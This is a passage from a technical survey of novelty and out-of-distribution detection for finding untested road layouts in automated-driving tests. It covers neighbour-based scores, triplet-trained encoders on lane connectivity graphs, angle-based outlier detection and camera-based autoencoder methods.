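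The paper recommends using ULEF with UMAP and KNNSOS with Barnes-Hut-SNE. ULEF is its preferred score, partly because UMAP handles large datasets well. The differences between the two scores are small, so an engineer who already uses one of the mapping techniques can use the matching score and avoid building a second graph.

### The drive from the A9 into Ingolstadt

The five-class experiment tests whether a score can separate road types on average, while the A9 test shows the scores along one route. The base set ended at the exit Ingolstadt-Süd, and the scored route led from there to the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt. All the images came from the map, so no car drove the route for this test.

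The result is a map with a coloured dot at each node. Green means a low novelty score and red a high one, relative to the range of scores within the base set. The route starts on the highway, where most dots are green. The first red dot marks the added northbound lane, an arrangement that Wurst and colleagues think is very likely absent from the base set. The other red dots on the highway are mainly at merging and leaving lanes. Most dots in the city are red, except on the greener stretch just after the highway.

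The most interesting result of the test is that the score detected the added lane from geometry alone. A filter on road type would have missed it because the map labels the whole stretch as highway.

The test is limited, though, because it covers one route and includes no count of false flags or misses. It also has no threshold, so the reader has to judge where yellow ends and red begins. The colour scale depends on the most extreme image in the base set, so one very strange interchange near Munich would make everything in Ingolstadt look greener. The highway part of the route is a continuation of the same A9 that supplied the base set, so the green dots there do not show that the score would accept a highway in another region.

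### Computing cost

Finding the neighbours is the slowest part of computing all these scores. Breunig and colleagues measured the time this takes for LOF on up to several hundred thousand points. An index, a data structure that speeds up the search, worked very well with two or five dimensions but became much less effective with 10 or 20. For data with very many dimensions, they expect that the program must compare every item with every other, so the computing time grows with the square of the number of items.

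Comparing one new image with all 5,447 images in a base set of highways takes about 22 million pixel differences, which an ordinary computer can calculate in well under a second. At one byte per pixel, the whole base set fits into about 22 megabytes. A base set of a million images would take up about 4 gigabytes and require about 4 billion differences per new image. This is acceptable for an overnight run on a desktop computer, but less suitable for a car that takes many pictures per second.

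Once the program has found the neighbours, the graph scores take little extra computation. KNNSOS can go through the images one by one and update the scores of each image's neighbours, so it never has to search for the images that have a given image as a neighbour. ULEF takes more computation than USLEF because it fills in similarities. Wurst and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between computation and accuracy.

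Approximate search can also reduce search time, though it may miss a few of the true neighbours. Schubert and Gertz report that it has been surprisingly effective for detecting outliers, because the errors may be larger for outliers than for normal points. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), which applies kNN to a neural network's features, also suggests approximate search and stores the features at lower numerical precision to save memory.

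Keeping the whole base set in memory makes updates simple for a tester, because adding the images of a tested road does not require retraining a network. However, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists as a limitation of kNN that the stored data do not reduce to a summary of fixed size, and that any update means maintaining an index.

### Newer scores based on neighbours and diversity

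Plain kNN is still used as a baseline for image classifiers, often with only a small sample of the training data. The baseline in *MahaVar* (2026) searches a random 1% of the training images, with *k* = 3 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 1 for CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes of object. Sampling so few images would be risky for road layouts. One percent of the 5,447 highway images is about 54, and a random sample of that size would probably miss most of the unusual interchanges, which would then look novel even though they belong to the known roads.

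A more recent alternative asks how much a new image adds to the diversity of the known ones. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the Vendi Score, which can be read as the effective number of different items in a collection. In the version they use within each class, the score is

VS = 1 / ∑ *K*ᵢⱼ²,

where *K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between items *i* and *j* divided by the number of items, and the sum runs over all pairs. Three identical highway images have a Vendi Score of 1. Adding a fourth identical image leaves it at 1. Adding a living street with no similarity to the highways raises it to 1.6, and the novelty of the living street is the increase in the logarithm, ln(1.6) ≈ 0.47.

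The full method works on features from a trained classifier. It computes the increase for each class and adds the results, giving more weight to classes with higher predicted probability. In some settings it also subtracts a score for the whole dataset. To save time, Pasarkar and Dieng summarise each class by the main direction of its features, so the program does not search the training images for each new image.

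They compared the method with 11 others, kNN among them, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

| Known images | AUC, kNN | AUC, Vendi | FPR95, kNN | FPR95, Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.931 | 27.5% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 56.2% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.791 | 0.885 | 53.3% | 39.0% |

The gain in AUC over kNN is less than one percentage point on the two smaller collections and much larger on ImageNet. However, the kNN figures on ImageNet may be unreliable. They are averages over three networks, and the detailed results for two of the networks are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. A safer comparison on ImageNet is with RMDS++, the second-best method, which has an AUC of 0.868 and an FPR95 of 45.1%.

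The method is also fast. With one of the networks, it takes 0.78 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, including the time to run the classifier, compared with 64.66 milliseconds for RMDS++. Pasarkar and Dieng give no time for kNN, but they describe its search as a significant overhead. Using only 1% of the training data did not lower the average AUC, which was 0.890, compared with 0.886 for the full set. They attribute this partly to the classifier's probabilities, which do not depend on sample size.

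Those probabilities cannot weight the score for road layouts, because a base set of highways has only one class. Without the weighting, the AUC on ImageNet fell from 0.893 to 0.850 for one network, but by less than 0.02 for the other two. With a single class, the score also reduces to the angle between an image's features and the main direction of all highway images. An ordinary exit that differs from the typical straight road could then score higher than a straight road with an odd extra lane, which is the fault LOF was meant to correct.

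Engineers could divide the highways into classes such as straight stretches, exits and interchanges. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proposes a version of kNN that would also need such classes, since it compares the distance to the closest class with the distances to the others. Both methods would require labelled highway images and a classifier trained on them, whereas LOF and the graph scores need only the images.

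## Learning a representation in which similar road layouts lie close together

A neighbour-based score depends on how the distance between images is measured, and pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two road layouts are. Suppose an infrastructure image of 64 by 64 pixels shows a T-junction. A road four pixels wide runs through the middle from bottom to top, and a side road of the same width leaves it to the right, covering 4 × 30 = 120 pixels. Rotating the image by 180 degrees moves the side road to the left, which changes 240 pixels. Removing the side road changes only 120, so by pixel distance the T-junction is closer to a straight road than to the same junction rotated.

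The sensitivity to small shifts is an even bigger problem. Moving the straight road sideways by its own width, about 6 m on the ground, changes 512 pixels, more than four times as many as adding the junction. Rotating every image to the driving direction would not help, because both roads already point upwards.

In their 2021 paper, Wurst and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each infrastructure image into 50 numbers, its latent representation, so that similar layouts get similar numbers. They then computed novelty scores from these numbers instead of the 4,096 pixels. The images still came from map data, and the aim was still to find untested roads offline.

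### Deciding when two layouts are the same

To train such a network, the researchers used the map to decide which layouts count as similar, so they didn't have to label images by hand. For each image, their software builds a connectivity graph whose vertices are pieces of lane and whose edges show which lanes lead into one another or run side by side. The software starts from the lane at the centre of the image and keeps every piece a car could reach within five seconds at the speed limit, up to and including the first junction, along with the neighbouring lanes.

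Two layouts count as similar if their graphs are isomorphic, which means that the vertices of one can be paired with the vertices of the other so that all the edges match. Formally, there must be a one-to-one mapping *p* between the vertices such that

(*u*, *v*) is an edge of the first graph ⟺ (*p*(*u*), *p*(*v*)) is an edge of the second.

For example, suppose lane A leads to lanes B and C at one highway exit, and lane X leads to lanes Y and Z at another. Pairing A with X, B with Y and C with Z matches both edges, so the graphs are isomorphic. At a merge, lanes P and Q both lead to R. This graph also has three vertices and two edges, but it isn't isomorphic to the exit graphs because none of its lanes leads to two others. In his dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Domain Knowledge Guided Representation Learning for Traffic Scenarios*, Wurst (2024) suggests counting vertices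 and their incoming and outgoing edges first, because these quick checks rule out many pairs of graphs before the slower search for a mapping.

The graph contains no lengths, widths or angles, so a tight roundabout and a wide one with the same exits count as the same layout. It does not distinguish left from right either, so the T-junction from the example above should keep the same graph when turned round. But any two layouts that differ in connectivity count as equally dissimilar, so a roundabout with three exits is as dissimilar to one with four as it is to a straight highway.

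Under the five-second rule, the distance each graph covers depends on the speed limit. At 130 km/h a car travels about 180 m in five seconds, but the image extends only 50 m from its centre. Two highway images could therefore look identical but have different graphs if one highway has an exit beyond the edge of the image, unless the downloaded map also ends before the exit. At 7 km/h the car travels only about 10 m. If the map gives living streets that speed limit, most of their graphs would contain no junction and would match those of many other small streets.

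### Training on triplets

The network learns from three images at a time. The first, called the anchor, is a random image from the training data. The positive example is another image whose graph is isomorphic to the anchor's, and the negative example is one whose graph is not. In face recognition, a well-known use of this technique, the anchor and the positive example are two photographs of the same person, and the negative example shows someone else.

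The part of the network that turns an image into 50 numbers is called the encoder. If *d*(a, p) is the squared distance between the numbers for the anchor and the positive example, and *d*(a, n) the squared distance between those for the anchor and the negative example, the triplet loss is

*L*(triplet) = max(*α* + *d*(a, p) − *d*(a, n), 0).

The margin *α* determines how much farther away the negative example has to be before the loss reaches zero.

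Suppose *α* = 1 and the encoder produces two numbers per image instead of 50. It places the anchor, a roundabout with four exits, at (0, 0), another four-exit roundabout at (1, 1), and a three-exit roundabout at (1.5, 0.5). The squared distances from the anchor are 1² + 1² = 2 and 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, so the loss is 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5. Training changes the encoder to reduce this loss. If the second four-exit roundabout moves to (0.6, 0.8), its squared distance falls to 1 and the loss becomes max(1 + 1 − 2.5, 0) = 0. The triplet then has no further effect on the encoder unless later training moves the images.

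How much the encoder learns depends on the negative example. A highway at (3, 0) would be so far from the anchor that the loss would already be zero, and the encoder would learn nothing from it. A negative example closer to the anchor than the positive one gives a large loss, but using many of these early in training can lead to a poor solution. Wurst and colleagues therefore looked for negative examples that were farther from the anchor than the positive one, but by less than the margin, like the three-exit roundabout above.

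The triplet loss gives the encoder no reason to distinguish a tight roundabout from a wide one if their graphs match. To preserve the shape of the road, the researchers added a decoder, a second network that redraws the anchor image from its 50 numbers. The reconstruction loss is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the original and the redrawn image, and training minimises

*L* = *L*(triplet) + *L*(reconstruction).

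They used the decoder because the shape of a road may itself make it novel, and because they assume that the representation of an unknown image is more reliable if its neighbours look alike. Scoring a new image requires only the encoder.

They tried four encoders. Two were residual networks (ResNets), which apply small filters across the image in many layers and add the input of each block of layers to its output. The smaller one has about 0.3 million adjustable parameters, and the other, the standard ResNet-18, has 11 million. The other two encoders were vision transformers, with 0.2 and 6.7 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and calculates how much each patch should affect the processing of the others. Each patch covers 12.5 m by 12.5 m of road, so a small roundabout spans several patches.

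### Scoring by angles

Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) is the best-performing score in the paper's recommended setup. The algorithm draws lines from the test image to other images in the latent space, measures the angle between each pair of lines, and computes how much these angles vary. An image inside a cluster has neighbours on all sides, so the angles vary widely. If the image is far outside the cluster, the others all lie in roughly the same direction, so the angles are small and vary little.

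Suppose four known images lie at (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). For a new image in the middle of them, at (10, 0), four of the six angles are 90 degrees and two are 180 degrees, so their variance is 1,800 square degrees. For a new image at (0, 0), the angles range from 0 to about 11 degrees, and their variance is about 11 square degrees. A low variance therefore indicates a novel image. The full method also gives less weight to distant images. Wurst and colleagues used a faster version that includes only the *k* nearest neighbours.

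With highways again as the base set, ABOD reached an AUC of 0.700 on pixels and 0.956 on the best learned features. The researchers also tested LOF, their own ULEF and two further methods. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits separate an image from the rest, with few splits indicating novelty. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary around the base set. The AUCs on learned features were:

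| Encoder | Losses used | LOF | ULEF | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | ABOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet | triplet only | 0.913 | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.892 |
| Small ResNet | both | 0.954 | 0.696 | 0.933 | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-18 | reconstruction only | 0.696 | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.784 |
| ResNet-18 | both | 0.949 | 0.781 | 0.917 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| Small vision transformer | both | 0.730 | 0.689 | 0.698 | 0.910 | 0.920 |
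| Large vision transformer | both | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.707 | 0.937 | 0.956 |

All five methods do better on every set of learned features than on pixels, where ULEF scores 0.612 and three of the others fall below chance. On ResNet-18 features, ABOD reaches 0.784 with the reconstruction loss alone and 0.956 when the triplet loss is added, so compressing the images accounts for the smaller part of the improvement over pixels.

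ULEF gains much less. It stays between 0.69 and 0.79 on learned features, and for ResNet-18 the triplet loss changes it by only 0.005. This small gain is disappointing because the group had recommended ULEF a year earlier, and the paper does not explain it.

According to the paper's text, ABOD performs best overall, but the highest AUC in the paper's table is 0.959, from the one-class SVM on the small ResNet without a decoder. The dissertation repeats both the claim and the table. The SVM's lead of 0.003 over ABOD probably means little, since the table gives one figure per combination and no spread over repeated training runs. ABOD is still a sensible choice because its performance depends less on the encoder. With both losses, its AUC never falls below 0.920, while LOF's drops from 0.954 on the small ResNet to 0.730 on the small vision transformer.

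Larger encoders bring little benefit here. ResNet-18 has about 37 times as many parameters as the small ResNet, but with both losses it improves ABOD by only 0.002. The vision transformers benefit more from size. In a two-dimensional map of the latent representations, the small transformer mixed highways with other multi-lane roads, while the large one separated them.

### What the decoder adds

The decoder does not consistently raise the AUC. For the small ResNet, it raises the AUC of ABOD from 0.892 to 0.954 but lowers that of ULEF from 0.775 to 0.696. The AUC only measures how well the scores separate highways from other roads, but Wurst and colleagues added the decoder to improve the order among individual images.

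To measure this, they found each image's *k* nearest neighbours in the latent space, averaged the pixel distances between the image and those neighbours, and then averaged the results over all images. A low value means that images with similar latent representations also look alike. With *k* = 5, the decoder reduced this local distance from 25.61 to 16.90 for the small ResNet. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a distance of 25.61 is equivalent to switching about 656 of the 4,096 pixels from black to white, and 16.90 to switching about 286.

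Local distance somewhat favours the decoder, because the reconstruction loss also penalises pixel differences. The triplet loss helps too, which is more surprising because it doesn't compare pixels. Adding it to the reconstruction loss lowers ResNet-18's local distance from 18.28 to 17.07. The two vision transformers do best, at 16.00 and 16.12, so the paper recommends the large one together with ABOD.

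This ordering helps an engineer decide whether a flagged road deserves a test. The nearest known images show what the road resembles. If they share its connectivity and look similar, the engineer can probably see what is unusual about the flagged road. Without the decoder, the nearest images may share its connectivity but differ so much in shape that the engineer learns little from them.

### Training on the roads that should count as unknown

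Wurst and colleagues trained the encoder on about 70,000 layouts from Upper Bavaria and the counties around Ingolstadt: roughly 19,900 single-lane roads, 18,000 crossings, 16,900 roundabouts, 13,400 highways and 1,700 other multi-lane roads. The training data also contained the rural and city images that the test later treated as unknown, along with their connectivity graphs, so the triplet loss could push those images away from the highways during training.

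The researchers did this deliberately, because map data are plentiful and only the base set defines what is known. To a tester, a road is "unknown" if nobody has tested the driving system on it, even if it has been on the map for years. The encoder can therefore learn once from all the mapped roads, and it doesn't need retraining when the base set grows.

Methods based on reconstruction error lack this advantage. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and redraws images, on the known images only, so each change to the known set requires retraining. They use the redrawing error as the novelty score, since the network should redraw unfamiliar images badly. Wurst and colleagues trained three such baselines on highways alone. The plain redrawing error gave an AUC of 0.855, and a version that also includes errors in the hidden layers gave 0.845. The third, f-AnoGAN, which redraws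 images with a separately trained image generator, gave 0.758.

The best triplet encoder beats these baselines by at least 0.1, but it was also trained on city and rural roads and the baselines were not, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data. Comparing the two versions of ResNet-18 is fairer because they used the same images, although the version with the triplet loss also used graphs that marked the test roads as different from most highways.

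This weakens the claim that the method detects unknown layouts, if "unknown" means absent from the encoder's training data. The results support the narrower claim that an encoder trained on a region's map can help find the roads in that region that testers have not covered. A stricter experiment would leave all roundabouts out of both the encoder's training data and the base set, then check whether they still get high scores. The encoder might place an unfamiliar roundabout far from everything else, or it might place it among the known roads because the ring resembles an ordinary bend.

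Accuracy may also drop somewhat in new regions. For the group's 2022 model, described below, Wurst reports an AUC by road category of 0.892 on roads from Saarland, which is outside the training region, compared with 0.991 in the original paper. Saarland has the same general types of road as Bavaria, so this does not test the harder case of a new kind of layout.

An engineer who has the map could also skip the network and compare the graphs directly. A new road has unfamiliar connectivity if its graph is not isomorphic to that of any road in the base set. The dissertation describes such a procedure as a fallback. The reason it flags a road is easy to trace, but it misses unusually tight bends and gives only a yes-or-no answer. The learned distances can rank thousands of new roads by novelty and take shape into account. Direct comparison is the obvious baseline for a network trained on these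 same graphs, but unfortunately the 2021 table does not include it.

### Adding the vehicle's route and motion

In *Expert-LaSTS* ("expert-knowledge guided latent space for traffic scenarios"), Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) extended the representation to include what the car does on the road. This matters because the same roundabout can be an easy test for a car taking the first exit and a harder one for a car going most of the way round.

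Each scenario consists of an infrastructure image and six seconds of the car's path. The image covers an area of 200 m by 200 m at 100 by 100 pixels. The researchers took about 70,000 layouts from OpenStreetMap and simulated the driving in SUMO, with dense traffic around the car. One encoder processes the image, another processes the path, and a third network combines their outputs into 64 numbers.

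To compare routes, the software marks the lane where the drive starts with a 2, every other lane the car uses with a 1 and the remaining lanes with a 0. Two drives have the same route if the mapping that matches their graphs also matches these marks. Training then uses four scenarios at a time:

- the anchor,
- a scenario with the same connectivity and the same route,
- a scenario with the same connectivity but a different route,
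- a scenario with different connectivity.

If *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the squared distances from the anchor to the other three, in the order listed, the losses are

*L*(graph) = max(*α*(graph) + *d*₂ − *d*₃, 0),

*L*(route) = max(*α*(route) + max(*α*(motion), *d*₁) − *d*₂, 0),

*L*(motion) = |(1 − *s*)*α*(motion) − *d*₁|.

The similarity *s* compares the speed and acceleration of two drives on the same route. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of one recording to align it with the other. Two drives with identical speed and acceleration have *s* = 1, and the least similar pair on that route has *s* = 0.

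For example, suppose all three margins are 1, as in the paper, and two drives through a roundabout take the same exit with a similarity of 0.7. The target for *d*₁ is 0.3. If the encoder produces *d*₁ = 0.5, *d*₂ = 1.6 and *d*₃ = 2.9, the motion loss is 0.2. The route loss is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, because a drive to another exit should be at a squared distance of at least 2. The graph loss is 0, because *d*₃, the squared distance to the different layout, exceeds *d*₂ by more than 1. As in the earlier model, a decoder and a reconstruction loss keep similar-looking scenarios together, but the decoder now draws both the road and the car's path.

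The choice of negative examples strongly affects which layouts the representation separates. Wurst and colleagues clustered the scenarios and measured how many ended up in the right group, once for broad road categories and once for the 704 different connectivity graphs. When they drew negative examples at random from all layouts with different connectivity, accuracy was 0.839 for categories and 0.900 for graphs. When they drew them only from other road categories, so that a roundabout was never a negative example for another roundabout, accuracy rose to 0.996 for categories but fell to 0.611 for graphs. Engineers who want to find an unusual roundabout among ordinary ones therefore also need negative examples from the same category for training.

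The number of values in the representation also matters. In the dissertation, reducing it from 64 to 4 barely changed the clustering accuracy for road categories such as highways and roundabouts, which went from 0.817 to 0.806. The accuracy for graphs, which describe how the lanes connect, fell from 0.553 to 0.166, so four values are far too few to capture these connections.

The representation does not include other vehicles. Wurst argues that another vehicle matters only if it changes the car's path. This simplification is convenient for grouping recordings but risky for finding safety problems. A car that fails to notice a pedestrian follows the same path as a car on an empty street, and a tester would want to distinguish the two.

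Combining road and motion also makes a high score harder to interpret, because either may be unfamiliar. The dissertation proposes an extension that applies a triplet loss to the image encoder's own output, so engineers could score the road separately. This raised the clustering accuracy for graphs from 0.553 to 0.636 but lowered it for road categories from 0.817 to 0.682.

### Later representations of roads and scenarios

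Some later work avoids the strict requirement that graphs match exactly. In self-supervised learning, a network receives two altered versions of one input and learns to give them similar representations, so nobody has to define when two different inputs count as similar. Photographs are often altered by cropping them at random. Balasubramanian, Wurst and colleagues (2022) point out in *ExAgt* that this works for a picture of a swan, because both crops probably show some of the swan, but not for a traffic scene, where one crop may show a junction and the other an unrelated stretch of road.

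They altered the scenes in two ways that suit traffic better than the standard alterations. The first keeps only the parts connected to the car. It starts with the lanes the car uses, adds neighbouring lanes and lanes of the same junction, then adds the vehicles on those lanes, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The second simulates a sensor with a limited range and field of view, for example 25 m and 30 degrees, and removes the vehicles outside it. On Argoverse, a dataset of recorded traffic, these alterations gave better classification and clustering than the standard ones alone. The method still needs a lane map during training, and the experiments did not test the detection of new road layouts.

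Other researchers give the network a graph instead of an image. Mütsch, Zipfl and Polley (2025), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs*, represent a traffic scenario as a graph that changes over time and use self-supervised learning to compress it into a list of numbers. Engineers can then search for the recorded scenarios most similar to a given one. On nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, the method grouped related scenarios without class labels. A graph does not depend on where the road lies in the image or which way it points, so the shifted road and the turned T-junction would not be a problem. However, the engineer must choose in advance which road properties the graph includes.

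Climent Pardo (2025), in *Learning Isometric Embeddings of Road Networks using Multidimensional Scaling*, proposes travel time as the measure of distance within a road network. Two cars on opposite carriageways may be a few metres apart but unable to interact, while cars approaching a junction from different directions may soon meet. His proposal assigns coordinates *X* to the points of the network by minimising

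stress = ∑ *w*ᵢⱼ (*d*ᵢⱼ − ‖*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ‖)²,

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the travel time between points *i* and *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of that pair. The match is rarely perfect. Four points that are all equally far apart, for instance, do not fit on a flat map. Climent Pardo intends the coordinates for planning a car's movements and does not test them on novelty detection. For that purpose, engineers would still need a way to compare one network with another, since the method only arranges points within a single network.

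*Road Network Representation Learning with the Third Law of Geography* (2024) combines OpenStreetMap data with Google's street-view images to learn a representation of individual roads in two cities. Its tests include predicting a road's function and average traffic speed, and matching a photograph to its road. Street-view images could show some details that infrastructure images omit, such as the paving of a living street, but they also reintroduce differences in weather, light and parked cars.

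The Ingolstadt group's recent work relies much less on the road. In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) define a new scenario as starting when the automated car should do something different. A car that follows another in its lane remains in the same scenario whether the highway is straight or curved. Recordings do not show what the car should have done, so the researchers detect changes in what it did, such as braking or changing lanes. Their network receives the positions, speeds and accelerations of up to nine vehicles, but no image of the road.

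By this definition, an unfamiliar layout needs its own test only if it requires different behaviour. That would shorten a test catalogue for the planning software, since many new bends and lane arrangements require nothing new from the driver. The definition is less suitable for testing perception, because a lane detector may fail on a layout where the correct behaviour is to stay in lane, and a catalogue organised by behaviour could group that layout with thousands of easy ones.

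## Detecting unfamiliar roads from the vehicle's own camera

Most of these representations start from a map or recorded traffic. A car on an unfamiliar road may have neither, but it could compute a novelty score from its camera image without a map or a known position. The drawback is that the image shows much more than the road layout.

When a car leaves a highway for a living street, the lane lines disappear from its camera image and house fronts, parked cars and pedestrians appear. Any of these changes could raise the score. Wurst and colleagues' infrastructure images, by contrast, contain only lanes and markings.

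A photograph can be written as *x* = *g*(*r*, *e*, *c*), where *r* is the road layout, *c* is the camera and its position in the car, and *e* is everything else, including light, weather, buildings and traffic. The novelty score *s*(*x*) can increase when any of the three differs from the base set. To show that a score detects unfamiliar layouts, a tester has to change *r* and keep *e* and *c* as similar as possible.

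*Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) describes a method that writes a short explanation for each image it classifies as novel. The explanations mix features of the road with other details of the scene. One mentions a residential street, a moving red car, a parked blue pickup truck, palm trees and a partly cloudy sky. Another lists a pedestrian crossing, a construction crane and a glass façade. A reader cannot tell from either explanation whether the method would still classify the street as novel without the palm trees or the crane.

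*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) from the distribution of its sensor data. People describe an ODD by weather, road features and traffic, but a monitor receives only sensor data. That data changes when the vehicle reaches a new kind of road, and also when it drives a familiar road with a new camera.

Differences between cameras and places can also make the known images so varied that little stands out from them. Kratz (2019), in *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, considered BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos of about 40 seconds each. He left it out after initial tests showed it was harder than the other datasets, probably because its many separate drives include more types of landscape and more camera angles. Even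 with labels, the type of scene is not easy to recognise. *BDD100K* (2018), the paper presenting the dataset, reports that a network trained for this purpose reached an average accuracy of only about 50 to 60% across weather and scene types.

### Redrawing the image and measuring the error

Early camera studies mostly used reconstruction error, like the autoencoder baselines for infrastructure images. The procedure has four steps:

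1. Train the autoencoder on images of known roads, so that each redrawn image matches its original as closely as possible.
2. Compute the error for each training image. With *K* pixels, original values *x*ₖ and redrawn values *y*ₖ, the mean squared error is MSE = (1/*K*) ∑ (*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)².
3. Choose a threshold, for example the value that 99% of the training errors stay below.
4. Redraw each new image and classify it as novel if its error exceeds the threshold.

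Compression is essential to detecting unfamiliar roads with an autoencoder. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes an autoencoder that passes images of 60 by 160 pixels through a layer of 16 values. Sixteen values cannot hold 9,600 arbitrary pixels, so the network has to rely on what the training images have in common, such as asphalt at the bottom and sky at the top. If a new scene lacks these regularities, the redrawn image should be wrong in many places.

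The use of autoencoders to detect unfamiliar inputs is older than modern self-driving research. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, credit the basic principle to a 1995 paper by Japkowicz and colleagues. In 2017 Richter and Roy applied it to a model race car that drove through hallways with a collision-avoidance network. Their autoencoder could recognise unfamiliar surroundings, but they warned that pixel error would not work well if the training images varied more, as they do on real roads.

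In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) avoided using a separate autoencoder by adding a second decoder to a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The new decoder reconstructs the input image from the network's own features. They froze the segmentation part while training this decoder, so segmentation accuracy did not change. They trained on simulated driving at dawn and tested on other seasons, lighting and weather.

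Sämann and Gross measured the quality of the redrawing as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error for pixel values between 0 and 1. An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB, and a lower PSNR means a worse copy. Most known images scored between 18 and 22 dB and most novel ones between 13 and 20 dB, so the scores of single images overlapped. Averaging the scores over sequences of 50 images separated the two groups completely.

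At five images per second, collecting 50 images takes ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 m. That delay may be acceptable for detecting nightfall, but a car can cross an unfamiliar junction in less than ten seconds. The known and novel test images also came from the same two driving sequences, so the road hardly differed between them. The perfect separation is therefore evidence that the error depends strongly on light and weather.

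### Why unfamiliar scenes can have low errors

Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder on real road images from Mountain View, California, with pixel error as the loss. It produced blurred copies of both known and novel scenes, so the errors did not separate the two. Enlarging the compressed layer may reduce the blur, but it also makes it easier for the network to copy novel scenes.

Rausch and colleagues demonstrated the copying problem on handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on digits detected letters as novel because letters have a different structure. But when they trained a plain autoencoder on only seven of the ten digits, it failed to flag many examples of the other three as novel, since those digits consist of much the same strokes. An unfamiliar junction may present the same problem because it consists of asphalt, kerbs and white lines that the network has already learned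 to reconstruct.

A novel scene can have a low reconstruction error if it is simple. In one of Kratz's experiments, the known images showed a simulated highway in sunshine and the novel ones showed the same highway in heavy fog. The reconstruction error of one autoencoder gave an AUC of 0.330, which means that foggy images usually had lower errors than sunny ones. Fog hides detail that the autoencoder would otherwise have to reproduce. An empty road through fields could also have a low error, and so be mistaken for a familiar scene, when the known images show highways with lorries, bridges and signs.

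Another autoencoder in the thesis, with nearly the same architecture but different training, reached 0.969 on the same foggy images. So not every network fails this way, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Even on infrastructure images, which contain no fog or traffic, the redrawing error performed worse than the best learned distances (see the previous section).

### Comparing what matters for driving

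One remedy is to remove irrelevant parts of the photograph before redrawing it. Chen and colleagues started with a network that predicts the steering angle from the image. They used a technique called VisualBackProp to turn each photograph into a mask of the pixels that contributed most to the network's prediction. The mask picked out features such as the edge of the road when the network had been trained on real steering angles, but not when it had been trained on random ones. The autoencoder then learned to redraw the masks instead of the photographs.

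They also replaced pixel error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of 11 by 11 pixels. For an original patch with mean *μ*₁ and variance *σ*₁², and a redrawn patch with mean *μ*₂ and variance *σ*₂²,

SSIM = (2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *c*₁)(2*σ*₁₂ + *c*₂) / [(*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *c*₁)(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *c*₂)],

where *σ*₁₂ is the covariance of the two patches and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. A perfect copy scores 1.

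Lane markings show why SSIM helps. Suppose a patch of road has a brightness of 0.3 and contains a white line one pixel wide with a brightness of 0.8. If the autoencoder blurs the patch into an even grey with the same mean brightness, the squared error is about 0.021. Making the whole patch brighter by 0.144 gives the same squared error. SSIM is close to 0 for the blurred patch, which has lost its line, and about 0.94 for the brighter one. A detector based on SSIM should therefore be less sensitive to a change in brightness and more sensitive to a missing line than one based on squared error.

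Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder on masks from the Mountain View images, then tested it on 500 more images from Mountain View and 500 from a model car on an indoor track. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the real roads and almost 0 for the track, and the method classified every track image as novel. Using pixel error instead of SSIM on the masks separated the two sets less clearly, and using pixel error on the original photographs separated them least.

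This is the closest the early camera studies came to isolating the road, since clouds and shop signs should drop out of the mask. But the test was easy, because an indoor track differs from a Californian road in almost every way. Using the steering network to select the relevant parts of the image is also risky. A network trained on highways has learned highway features, so its mask of a living street may contain random edges or nothing at all. Random edges would probably raise the score, but an empty mask would be very easy to redraw, so the street could be scored as familiar.

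Rausch and colleagues address this problem by comparing the meanings of images instead of their pixels. They give the example of two photographs of a zebra crossing that differ in few pixels, although the car has to stop for pedestrians in one and may drive on in the other. Their "fully semantic" method measures the difference between the original and the redrawn image by comparing the monitored network's outputs for the two. It also uses an autoencoder whose structure reflects the network's output classes.

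This method found all the novel images in the digit experiment. On a road, it might help detect an added lane that changes few pixels but changes where the car may go. However, the comparison depends on which classes the monitored network has. If it has only "straight highway" and "exit", it may assign the same wrong class to a living street and to its redrawn copy, and the difference would be zero. Rausch and colleagues tested only digits and letters, and left road scenes to later work.

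### Distance and density in pretrained features

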